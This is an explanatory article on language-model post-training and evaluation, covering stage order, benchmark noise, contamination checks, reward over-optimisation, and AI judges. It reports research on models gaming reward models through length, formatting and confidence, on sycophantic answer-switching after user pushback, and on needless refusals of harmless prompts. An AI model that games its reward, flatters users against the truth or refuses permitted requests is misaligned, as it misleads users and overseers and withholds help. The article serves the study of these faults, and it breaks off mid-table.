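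Olmo 3 thus does preference training before RLVR, while Rufus-Air does it afterwards. All the stages change the same parameters, so a later stage can undo the gains from earlier ones. In Olmo 3, AlpacaEval scores fell during RLVR for three of the four released Think and Instruct models, with the largest drop in the 32B Instruct model (from 69.7 to 59.8). Rufus-Air's order avoids this loss, but no later stage can repair any damage that RLHF does to maths or code. No published trial compares the two orders on the same model.

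### Specialists distilled into one model

Several large developers have moved away from a single chain of stages. Interconnects describes the method they now use, *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*, which Xiaomi introduced with MiMo-V2-Flash in January 2026:

1. Train a separate specialist for each area, such as maths, code or web search, with SFT followed by reinforcement learning.
2. Have one general model, the student, write its own answers to prompts from all the areas.
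3. Send each answer to the specialist for that area, and train the student to match the specialist's probabilities at every token.

At each position, the training minimises the KL divergence of the student $\pi_S$ from the specialist $\pi_T$, summed over the possible next tokens $v$:

$$\sum_v \pi_S(v)\,\log\frac{\pi_S(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

Suppose the student has written "Bread goes stale in the fridge because the" and gives "starch" and "moisture" a probability of 0.5 each as the next word, while the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.51 nats, and training pushes the student towards "starch" at that word, whereas a checker would give one score for the whole answer. The training is on-policy because the student wrote the text.

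Lambert and Timbers give three reasons for the change. Reinforcement learning on many areas at once now takes a lot of resources and eventually improves one ability while weakening another. Separate specialists take few resources to make, and a large organisation can train many of them in parallel. Researchers have also learned more about how to do on-policy distillation well. The evidence that abilities conflict is mixed, since Olmo 3's combined run did as well on the tests as runs devoted to one area. However, that run covered only four areas and included no long tasks with tools, where conflicts may be worse.

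DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each use more than ten specialists, and Nvidia distils its specialists in two rounds. Other developers use different methods. Microsoft trained three specialists for MAI-Thinking-1, fine-tuned one model on the specialists' written answers, then trained that model with another round of reinforcement learning. Z.ai trained GLM-5 in successive reasoning, agent and general stages, much like Rufus-Air.

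Nobody has shown publicly how much the new method adds. Timbers says he isn't sure how much better it is than the simpler method of fine-tuning on the specialists' answers. Nvidia found that the student often performs worse than the specialists, and that specialists with very different training don't combine well. Timbers also suspects that some changes in these recipes are due more to fashion than to thorough experiments. He points to Nemotron 3 Super, an earlier Nvidia model that gained a great deal from an RLHF stage when others were dropping theirs. Chang and colleagues didn't try specialists for Rufus-Air.

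### IFEval and IFBench

IFEval, released in 2023, measures how well a model follows instructions that a program can check. It has about 500 prompts with 25 kinds of instruction, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. Under the strict count that Chang and colleagues use, an answer passes only if it follows every instruction in the prompt. If failures were independent, a model that follows each instruction 90% of the time would pass a prompt with three instructions about 73% of the time.

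Developers can easily write training tasks for the 25 kinds of instruction in IFEval. Olmo 3's training prompts, for example, include constraints of these kinds. A high IFEval score may therefore mean only that the model has practised them. Valentina Pyatkin and colleagues released IFBench in 2025 to test whether models can also follow unfamiliar constraints. It has 58 new kinds of constraint, and a separate set for training.

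| Model | Measured by | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | Ai2 | 86.5 | 37.3 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Ai2 | 89.0 | 47.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | Ai2 | 93.8 | 68.1 |
| Z.ai's assistant | Amazon | 83.0 | 33.6 |
| Rufus-Air before instruction-following training | Amazon | 90.5 | 63.8 |
| Rufus-Air after it | Amazon | 94.5 | 77.8 |

Models with similar scores on IFEval can differ much more on IFBench. Olmo 3 leads Qwen 3 by 2.5 points on IFEval and 10.3 on IFBench.

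After Rufus-Air's instruction-following stage, the failure rate was about 40% lower on both benchmarks, falling from 9.5% to 5.5% on IFEval and from 36.2% to 22.2% on IFBench. The training therefore seems to have carried over to the unfamiliar constraints in IFBench about as well as to the familiar ones in IFEval, even though the IFBench score rose by 14.0 points and the IFEval score by only 4.0.

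Chang and colleagues had a large Qwen model expand a hand-written pool of constraints into 14,000 prompts, each with two to six constraints, and write the programs that check the answers. Some of these constraints may resemble those in IFBench, so it is uncertain how unfamiliar the IFBench constraints were. The team searched for shared wording, but that would miss the same kind of constraint in different words.

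### Reading Rufus-Air's results stage by stage

Chang and colleagues report scores before and after each stage on the tests that stage was meant to improve. The table lists one or two tests for each stage after SFT. An asterisk marks scores measured under different conditions from the "before" and "after" scores in the same row.

| Stage | Source of the reward | Test | Before | After | Finished model | Z.ai's assistant |
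|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | answer checkers | GPQA Diamond | 68.2 | 73.5 | 75.6 | 73.9 |
| Programming | code tests | LiveCodeBench v6 | 68.6 | 75.9 | 76.4* | 59.6* |
| Instruction following | programs and AI judge | IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 | 76.9 | 33.6 |
| | | MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 31.1 | 55.8 | 65.8 | 36.0 |
| General tool use | check of the resulting database | Tau2 retail (customer service) | 74.0 | 83.8 | 85.3* | 80.7* |
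| Software work | code tests | SWE-bench Verified | 65.6 | 67.8 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| Web search | AI judge | BrowseComp | 34.2 | 37.2 | 37.1 | 22.7 |
| RLHF | reward model | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 | 53.0 | 60.3 |

Each stage raised the score on the test it targeted, but later changes in those scores are harder to explain. MultiChallenge rose another ten points after the instruction-following stage, although no later stage targeted it, and the gain on SWE-bench Verified was gone by the end. Chang and colleagues didn't run either test after every stage, so they can't tell which stages caused these changes. IFBench also rose before the instruction-following stage, from 57.8 after SFT to 63.8, so the reasoning and programming stages may have helped.

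The programming stage mostly made the model more reliable. The share of problems solved on a single attempt rose by 7.3 points, while the share solved at least once in eight attempts rose by only 2.3 points, from 85.1% to 87.4%. The score of 75.9 is also slightly high, because the team kept the copy of the model that scored best during the run, and the best of many noisy measurements tends to be a lucky one.

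Creative writing is the only test on which Z.ai's assistant is still ahead. A program can't check whether a story is good, so the stages with programmed rewards couldn't train for creative writing directly.

### How much of a difference is noise

AIME has only 30 problems, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem of this kind, its score on an exam with $N$ independent problems has a standard error of

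$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{N}}$$

The standard error is 5.5 points for $p$ = 0.9 and $N$ = 30. The finished Rufus-Air scores 86.7 on AIME 2026 and Z.ai's assistant scores 86.5, a difference too small to show which is better. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so its standard error is smaller, about 3 points for a score near 74. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and its standard error is about 2 points for a score near 66.

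These figures describe how well a score predicts the result on another exam of the same kind. Comparing two models on the same exam removes some of that uncertainty, but the randomness in their answers remains. Developers reduce its effect by having each model attempt every problem many times and averaging the results, although this doesn't make 30 problems any more representative of mathematics.

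Ettinger and colleagues measured the remaining randomness by testing 14 models three times each. The average standard deviation was 1.48 points on GPQA, 0.88 on IFEval and 0.54 on AIME 2024, with 32 attempts per AIME problem. The difference between two single GPQA results therefore has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so a gap below about 4 could easily be due to chance. Many teams don't have enough compute for this much testing. Evaluation took 10 to 20% of Ai2's computing budget while it was developing the 7B model.

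By this standard, the 5.3-point gain on GPQA in Rufus-Air's reasoning stage is probably real. In the same stage, AIME 2025 fell by 2.8 points and AIME 2026 by 2.6. Chang and colleagues dismiss these falls as less than one problem's worth, but a score averaged over several attempts can reflect a real loss smaller than that. Their better argument is that repeated runs of the same copy differed by 4.6 points on AIME 2025. The fact that both scores fell makes a small real loss a little more likely, but doesn't establish it.

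The GPQA results show why repeated measurement matters. The model scored 73.5 after the reasoning stage and 67.9 after the programming stage. After the instruction-following stage, the same copy of the model scored 71.1 in one evaluation and 73.4 in another. The programming stage may have removed some scientific knowledge that later training restored, or much of the dip may be noise.

### Same test, different conditions

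The *test harness*, the software that runs a test, sets the wording of the question, the maximum length of the model's response, the tools the model can use and the method for finding the answer in the response. These settings can affect the score more than the model's training does.

Ettinger and colleagues left Rnj-1, a model by Essential AI, out of their comparison after it scored 16.1 on AIME 2025 in their harness, against the 43.3 its developers had reported. The model tended to write code even when not asked to, and the harness didn't run code in chat tasks. Their own report also contains unexplained differences. For example, K2-V2 Instruct scores 85.3 on IFEval in one results table and 68.7 in another.

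Tests of agents involve more software, so they can differ in more ways. In Tau2-Bench, a language model plays the customer. When Chang and colleagues replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Sonnet 5 in that role, the score of Z.ai's assistant on the retail tasks rose from 57.0 to 80.7. On BrowseComp, they let the model keep notes outside its limited working context. Switching this off lowered the score by 10.7 points, compared with the 3.0 points gained from the whole search stage.

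Chang and colleagues measured only the first four of the ten columns in Amazon's main comparison: Rufus-Air, Z.ai's assistant, INTELLECT-3 (another assistant built on the same base model) and Nemotron 3 Super. They copied the other six from model cards, reports and leaderboards. They found that published scores varied even for the same model, with AIME 2025 scores of 92.9, 90.4 and 89.5 for one Qwen model in three places, and MultiChallenge scores of 58.3 and 45.3 for GPT-OSS-120B, so a difference of a few points between a measured column and a copied one means very little.

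The comparison with Z.ai's assistant and INTELLECT-3 is the most informative because the base model and the harness are the same. However, except for web search, Chang and colleagues tested agents in the harness that Rufus-Air had trained in, which was new to the other two models. This may explain part of the lead on tasks such as Tau2 telecom, where Rufus-Air scores 93.0, INTELLECT-3 40.8 and Z.ai's assistant 32.7. For web search, they used tools that Rufus-Air had not trained with, so those results are better evidence of a general skill.

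### Looking for leaked test questions

Even with an identical harness, a comparison is unfair if one model has already seen the questions. Chang and colleagues searched Rufus-Air's training examples for test questions. Their program takes about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each question and removes any training example that contains at least half of one question's phrases.

A question of 27 words has 20 phrases of eight consecutive words. Changing one word in the middle of a copied question alters eight of those phrases, but the other 12 (60%) still match, so the program catches the copy. Changing both the 8th and 20th words alters 16 phrases and leaves only 20% matching, so the program misses the copy. It would also miss a full paraphrase or a translation.

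The team used the test to remove 3,529 examples from the SFT data. Of these, 3,321 matched Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and all of those came from a single synthetic dataset. Another 130 matched IFBench, 57 matched a set of expert questions, and 21 matched IFEval. The program also flagged 11,874 examples for SWE-bench Verified, but the team kept them because they shared only standard code for running tests. Ettinger and colleagues used a similar rule for Olmo 3's post-training data, with exceptions for stock phrases and strings of mathematical symbols.

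For maths and science questions, Chang and colleagues added a search by meaning. A model converted each text into a list of numbers, and people read the training examples whose numbers were closest to those of a test question. They confirmed 42 leaks that the phrase search had missed, while an exhaustive phrase search had found 26. Most of the 42 were copies of AIME 2024 problems, some lightly reformatted. The team removed these and all doubtful cases, 658 examples in total.

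Nobody outside Z.ai can run such a search on the base model's pretraining data, but exam dates allow a partial check. The 2026 AIME took place after the base model's release in 2025, so its problems can't have been in the pretraining text. If the model had memorised the 2025 exam, it should do noticeably worse on the 2026 one. Z.ai's assistant scores 84.2 on the 2025 exam and 86.5 on the 2026 exam, and Rufus-Air scores 88.3 and 86.7. These scores show no sign of memorisation, although the two exams may differ in difficulty. Any leak in pretraining would also have reached all three assistants built on this base, so it can't easily explain the differences between them.

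Finding a leaked question doesn't prove that it raised a score. The copy may lack the answer, or the model may have seen it once among billions of tokens and retained nothing useful. A developer can check by comparing scores on leaked and clean questions of similar difficulty, or by training the model again without the matches. With a fully open model such as Olmo 3, outsiders can run these checks too. Agents with web access can also look up answers during the test, so Chang and colleagues blocked websites that might publish the answers to their search tests.

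## Finding out what the training has spoiled

Most of the tests described so far measure skills that developers set out to improve. Training can also do damage that these tests miss. A policy may learn to write answers that score well with the reward model but not with people, or it may become wordy, overconfident, too ready to agree or too ready to refuse.

### Over-optimisation and its formula

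*Over-optimisation* occurs when training keeps raising the reward model's score after the answers have stopped improving. Measuring it with people would be expensive, because they would have to judge new answers at every point in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for people:

1. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" model and treated its scores as true quality.
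2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher.
3. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs.
4. They optimised a policy's answers against each proxy, using best-of-*n* sampling or PPO, and tracked both scores.

As optimisation continued, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold score for best-of-*n* followed

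$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

The constant $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel the improvement. Quality peaks at $d=a/(2b)$. With illustrative values of $a$ = 1 and $b$ = 0.25:

| Answers sampled (about) | KL (nats) | $d$ | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

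In this example, the best of 22,000 answers is no better than the best of six. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the formula was $R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$. PPO used far more KL than best-of-*n* to achieve the same improvement, so a safe limit in nats for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. A larger policy gained less from the same proxy, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL.

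The fall in true quality must have a cause other than random error in the proxy, such as errors that mostly affect answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If the proxy's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as true quality, half of every gain in the score would be real, and true quality would never go down.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula describing it in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, when quality is measured by GPT-4's verdicts.

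### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data raised the peak, but they found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of $K$ nats, the gain in quality is at most

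$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a new prompt. At best, the data can help the policy pick the best of those, and the best of many draws from a normal distribution improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ more nats of drift.

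To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels and used them to pick among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The peak gain grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of labelled pairs. This quantity rises by a factor of only 1.4 between 600 and 300,000 pairs. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, so the evidence for rapidly diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact curve. The trend persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels.

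Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies or use human preferences. Their rule can't directly provide a limit for PPO or GRPO because reinforcement learning uses KL so differently from best-of-*n*.

### Do ensembles, KL penalties and early stopping help?

An *ensemble* averages the scores of several reward models, which removes only the errors they don't share. If $J$ models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

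$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use the known formula for the variance of an average of correlated errors to calculate how many independent models an ensemble is equivalent to. If five models each have error variance $\sigma^2$ and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, their average score has an error variance of 0.6$\sigma^2$, which makes them equivalent to about 1.7 independent models. A thousand such models would be equivalent to no more than two. The correlation among open reward models may well be high, because many share a base model or training data.

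Disagreement within the ensemble is a poor warning sign, because if all five models overrate long answers, their scores for those answers will agree. Afrin and Shihab prove that a shared error can't be detected from the models' scores alone, so a developer needs some outside measure of quality. In experiments they cite, ensembles often reduced over-optimisation, especially when the members already differed before reward training, but shared faults remained.

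The KL penalty has a similar limit. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without the penalty. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping early would have, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge, because it limits the damage a faulty reward can do but doesn't correct the reward.

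In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that policies often exploit narrow peaks in the reward, where a small change in formatting raises the score sharply. They therefore tried a different penalty, on large gradients, which steers training towards flatter regions. In one run, a small language model graded school maths answers, and the gradient grew just as true accuracy collapsed. The new penalty prevented the collapse, and in RLHF it led to higher win rates than a KL penalty, according to a GPT judge. But a reward can also be wrong over a broad, flat region, for example by favouring long answers in general, and they don't show that their method helps there.

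Early stopping can work if the decision to stop is based on something other than the reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stopped training when a detector flagged reward hacking, and the resulting Llama 2 7B model beat one trained with a KL penalty, again according to GPT-4. *EvalStop* (2026) uses scores on separate tests instead. In simulation, 98% of the runs it stopped were over-optimised, and it wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. It has not yet been shown to work on real training runs.

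### Length and formatting

Writing longer answers is a common way for a policy to earn more reward without improving. To check for this, a developer can sample many answers to the same prompt before and after training and compare the scores of answers of similar length. In this invented example, each cell gives the share of answers and their average score:

| | Short answers | Long answers | Overall score |
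|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80%, score 4.0 | 20%, score 6.0 | 4.4 |
| After training | 20%, score 4.1 | 80%, score 6.1 | 5.7 |

The overall score rose by 1.3, but scores at a given length rose by only 0.1. The other 1.2 points came from writing long answers more often. The developer can repeat this comparison for other prompts and average the results.

Longer answers may be better, so this comparison doesn't prove that the reward model is biased. A second test keeps the content the same and changes only the length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one Amazon used for Rufus-Air, on school maths questions with three answers each. The correct answers averaged 171 words, the incorrect answers were about as long, and padded versions of the correct answers averaged 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer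 the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often with or without the padding.

All five failed this test, but in different directions. An older OpenAssistant model did no better than chance with the normal answers, but often picked the correct one when it was padded. Several newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and they seem to have overcorrected. Adding a length penalty to such a reward model would penalize long answers twice.

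The same approach works for formatting. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures formatting by counting paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. Developers can track these counts during training and check whether adding the markers to an otherwise unchanged answer raises its score.

When Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to a hedged wrong one, so training a policy with them could make it less likely to express doubt. The researchers reduced the length and doubt biases by finding and removing the direction in the reward model's internal representation that separated, for example, padded answers from concise ones, but this simple correction did not fix sycophancy.

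### When fixing length causes another fault

Removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama assistant with GRPO against Skywork's 8B Llama reward model. In some runs they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. They ran each setting with four random seeds, so a single bad run is unlikely to explain the result.

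Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, didn't change, so a developer who relied on that test would have missed the loss. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scoring a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction worked or moved the problem elsewhere. They recommend measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in answers chosen or written under the corrected reward, starting from at least two different models. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed included enough evidence to show that the bias was gone.

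Rufus-Air's length penalty carries the same risk, and the main results table by Chang and colleagues includes no measure of confidence. The penalty may well not have caused this damage, because both the policy and the penalty differed from those in the experiment.

### Sycophancy from pairs that look harmless

*Sycophancy* means flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. Blank and colleagues tested Olmo 3 Instruct 7B for one form of it, abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. They used 1,000 MMLU questions that all 49 models in the study had answered correctly. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." No objection named another answer. The sycophancy rate is the share of exchanges in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

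The rate was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after the final reinforcement learning stage. To find the cause, Blank and colleagues trained the SFT model separately on different parts of the DPO data:

| Further training after SFT | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| none | 12.5% |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3% |
| DPO on the AI-judged pairs | 21.1% |
| DPO on the full mix | 31.6% |
| DPO on the delta pairs | 38.1% |
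| DPO on the delta pairs with the labels swapped | 0.6% |

Delta pairs, which take every chosen answer from a stronger model and every rejected one from a weaker model, had the largest effect. The main text gives their rate as 35%, but the detailed results give 38.1%. Six other methods that learn from good and bad answers, including KTO, IPO and SimPO, produced rates between 32% and 45%.

Swapping the labels trains the model to prefer the weaker model's answers, so it is not a practical fix. With swapped labels, accuracy on the whole of MMLU was 39.3%, compared with 57.7% with the original labels. About a fifth of the swapped version's answers contained no recognisable choice.

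### The log-ratio of the teachers' rates

Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers in the delta pairs, had a sycophancy rate of 13.6%, and Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones, had a rate of 0.6%. The student's rate ended up far above both.

The DPO loss suggests how this could happen. DPO's implicit reward is a log-ratio of probabilities. If one teacher writes every chosen answer and another every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

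$$\log\frac{p_{\text{chosen}}(y)}{p_{\text{rejected}}(y)}$$

An answer therefore earns a high reward if the first teacher is much more likely to write it than the second, even if both write it rarely. Blank and colleagues estimate this reward for giving in from the teachers' sycophancy rates, $\ln(s_C/s_R)$. For the original pair, it is ln(13.6/0.6), or 3.1. They trained students on answers from 15 pairs of teachers, and this number accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. A selection of the results shows where it works and where it doesn't:

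| Teacher for chosen / rejected answers | Their sycophancy rates | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B / Qwen3 0.6B | 13.6% / 0.6% | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 4B / Qwen3 0.6B | 6.7% / 0.6% | 2.4 | 28.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B / OLMo 2 32B | 46.4% / 27.1% | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3 4B / Qwen3 14B | 6.7% / 5.3% | 0.2 | 6.6% |
| Qwen3 14B / Qwen3 4B | 5.3% / 6.7% | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B / OLMo 2 7B | 27.1% / 46.4% | −0.5 | 11.9% |
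| Qwen3 0.6B / Qwen3 32B | 0.6% / 13.6% | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The 4B and 14B Qwen models don't fit the rule. The 14B model gives in slightly less often, yet using it for the chosen answers doubled the student's rate. This suggests that a teacher's size, or the quality that comes with it, has its own effect. The OLMo 2 models support the rule. The smaller model is more sycophantic, and the student's rate was higher when that model wrote the chosen answers. The 15 pairs reuse the same nine teachers, so they provide less evidence than 15 independent pairs would.

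### Why filtering failed

The training pairs contain no obvious examples of the behaviour. Only 4% of the data are conversations of several turns, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 of those. In all 11, both answers comply with a reasonable request. An AI judge also found that the chosen answers agreed with the user's opinion slightly less often (5.9%) than the rejected ones (6.4%).

Blank and colleagues then looked for less obvious examples. They measured how DPO had changed the model's internal activity during pushback, and ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between their two answers matched that change. In earlier work, removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour. Here, removing as many as 60,000 didn't reduce sycophancy. They also used a second method to select the 25,000 pairs most likely to encourage giving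 in. Students trained on these pairs were hardly more sycophantic than those trained on 25,000 random pairs.

Training on random subsets of the delta pairs suggests why. The rate was 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 31.1% with 75,000, about the same as the full DPO model. If the signal is spread across all the pairs, removing 60,000 of the 260,000 in the full mix leaves more than enough to teach the behaviour.

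Changing which models write the answers seems more promising. The AI-judged pairs produced less than half the increase of the full mix, perhaps because their chosen answers came from many models rather than one especially sycophantic one. For Tülu 3 8B, whose preference data were entirely AI-judged, the sycophancy rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during DPO. When Blank and colleagues trained the same SFT model on delta pairs instead, the rate rose to 27.0%. They suggest choosing teachers with similar sycophancy rates or having a judge select answers from a large pool of models.

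### What the pushback test leaves out

The results depend heavily on how the user words the objection. DPO made the model give in more often to vague objections, but when the user named a specific wrong option, the SFT model already gave in 97.5% of the time, and the DPO model 96.7%.

The questions were also easy, since even the weakest model had answered them all. The models could reply only with a brief choice, and a model that could explain its answer might defend it better. The students had 7 or 8 billion parameters and came from just two families of recipes.

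The rate also doesn't show whether a model accepts a justified correction. A model that never changed its answer would score a perfect 0%, but it would be no use to someone who had spotted a real mistake. A fuller test would include wrong first answers and count how often the model corrects them.

### Lost safety behaviour and needless refusals

A model can fail by helping with harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones. A test needs both kinds of prompt, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones alone. Some of the harmless prompts should sound dangerous, such as "How do I kill a program that has frozen?"

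Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. A training stage raises the refusal rate for harmful requests from 90% to 95%, and for harmless ones from 1% to 3%. The model now refuses five more harmful requests and 198 more harmless ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious those five harmful requests are.

Preference training can also weaken safety behaviour by accident. This happened in 2024 when Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on pairs that favoured refusals, and when Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 on Arena votes.

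Published results for newer models do not always show what training has made worse. None of the 20 rows in Amazon's main comparison for Rufus-Air measures safety or needless refusals, although the last training stage, which used HH-RLHF prompts, could have made the model refuse more or less often.

### Checks to run after each stage

Each check should compare the new model with the one from before the stage, using the same prompts and settings.

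- *Earlier skills.* Repeat the main tests from previous stages, including those the new stage didn't target.
- *Independent quality.* Score several saved copies with a judge or test that played no part in the training. If the reward is still rising while this score falls, go back to an earlier copy.
- *Length and formatting.* Record answer length, paragraph breaks and bold text, and compare rewards between answers of similar length.
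- *Confidence.* Ask open-ended factual questions and check whether the model sounds more certain without being right more often.
- *Pushback.* Object to correct and incorrect answers, with and without naming an alternative, and count the changes for better and for worse.
- *Refusals.* Measure refusal rates separately for harmful prompts and for harmless ones that resemble them. With 200 prompts and a rate near 90%, the standard error is about 2 points, so small changes mean little.
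- *Reading.* Read the answers whose reward rose most during the stage, since a new trick for pleasing the reward model is likely to show up there first.

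## Comparing two models with an AI judge

Developers often ask a strong language model to judge which of two models gives better answers overall to open-ended requests, because no conventional program can decide that and human judges are slow and expensive. Checks for length, sycophancy or needless refusals can't replace this comparison, since each detects only one fault.

### The procedure

1. Fix the prompts before looking at any answers. They should resemble the requests the assistant will get, and none of them should appear in the training data.
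2. Have both models answer every prompt under the same conditions.
3. Show the judge each prompt with both answers, without naming the models, and ask which answer is better or whether they tie.
4. Ask again with the answers in the opposite order.
5. Count a win only if the judge prefers the same answer both times. If the two verdicts disagree, count a tie.
6. Report the win rate with an interval that shows how much of it could be luck.

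Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, proposed the rule in step 5 as the cautious option. For large sets of prompts, they suggest showing each pair only once, in random order, which halves the number of judgments. Under the cautious rule, a judge that tends to pick the first answer produces many ties. These ties pull the win rate towards 50%, which may hide a real difference between the models but won't create a false one.

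Suppose a new model gets 48 wins, 30 losses and 22 ties against an old one on 100 prompts. With $W$ wins and $T$ ties on $n$ prompts, its win rate $w$ and the standard error are

$$w=\frac{W+T/2}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{W+T/4}{n}-w^2\right)}$$

The win rate is 59%, with a standard error of 4.3 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 50.5% to 67.5%. The new model is probably better, but the interval only narrowly excludes 50%. If one win had been a loss, the interval would have started at 49.5%.

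Narrowing the interval to two points either way would take about 1,800 prompts. Collecting more verdicts on the same answers can't replace adding prompts. The two verdicts on a pair concern the same two answers, so the calculation should count each prompt once. If all 22 ties came from verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, treating the 200 verdicts as independent would give an interval of about 52% to 66%, which is too narrow.

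The interval also accounts only for random variation. A judge that overrates long answers will do so on all 1,800 prompts, so the estimate will be biased even though the interval is narrow.

### Vicuna's 90%

The method became popular through Vicuna, an open assistant released in early 2023 by LMSYS, a group of university researchers. LMSYS claimed that Vicuna had reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. According to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), GPT-4 generated 80 questions in eight categories, then scored Vicuna's answers out of 10 alongside those of each rival. Vicuna's scores totaled 638 and ChatGPT's 693, a ratio of 92%.

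This ratio compares scores, not wins. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's on only 45% of the questions, so ChatGPT won the other 55%. A ratio of scores also makes the weaker model look better than it is, because poor answers still earn points. LLaMA, the base model from which Vicuna was made, scored 513 against Vicuna's 694, so by the same arithmetic a model with no assistant training had 74% of Vicuna's quality.

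The scores were also not on a fixed scale. Vicuna's total ranged from 638 to 704, depending on which rival's answers GPT-4 compared with Vicuna's. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging programming and maths. Within months, some of the same researchers published a more careful test.

### MT-Bench and its agreement with people

MT-Bench has 80 hand-written questions, each with a follow-up. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 can compare two models' answers or grade each answer from 1 to 10.

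Zheng and colleagues also measured how well the judge agreed with people. They recruited 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, to compare answers from six models. For the first question of each conversation, the agreement was:

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The widely quoted 85% agreement rate counts only comparisons where both GPT-4 and the person picked a winner, which excludes about a third of them. Agreement ranged from about 70% for the most closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so a developer comparing two versions of the same model should expect agreement closer to 70%.

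When labellers disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its reasoning. They found it reasonable 75% of the time and were willing to change their choice 34% of the time. GPT-4 may have caught their mistakes, or its explanations may have been persuasive without being right.

An experiment with small models shows how quickly training can raise such a score. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different amounts of conversation:

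| Training text | MT-Bench (out of 10) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.74 | 35.2 |
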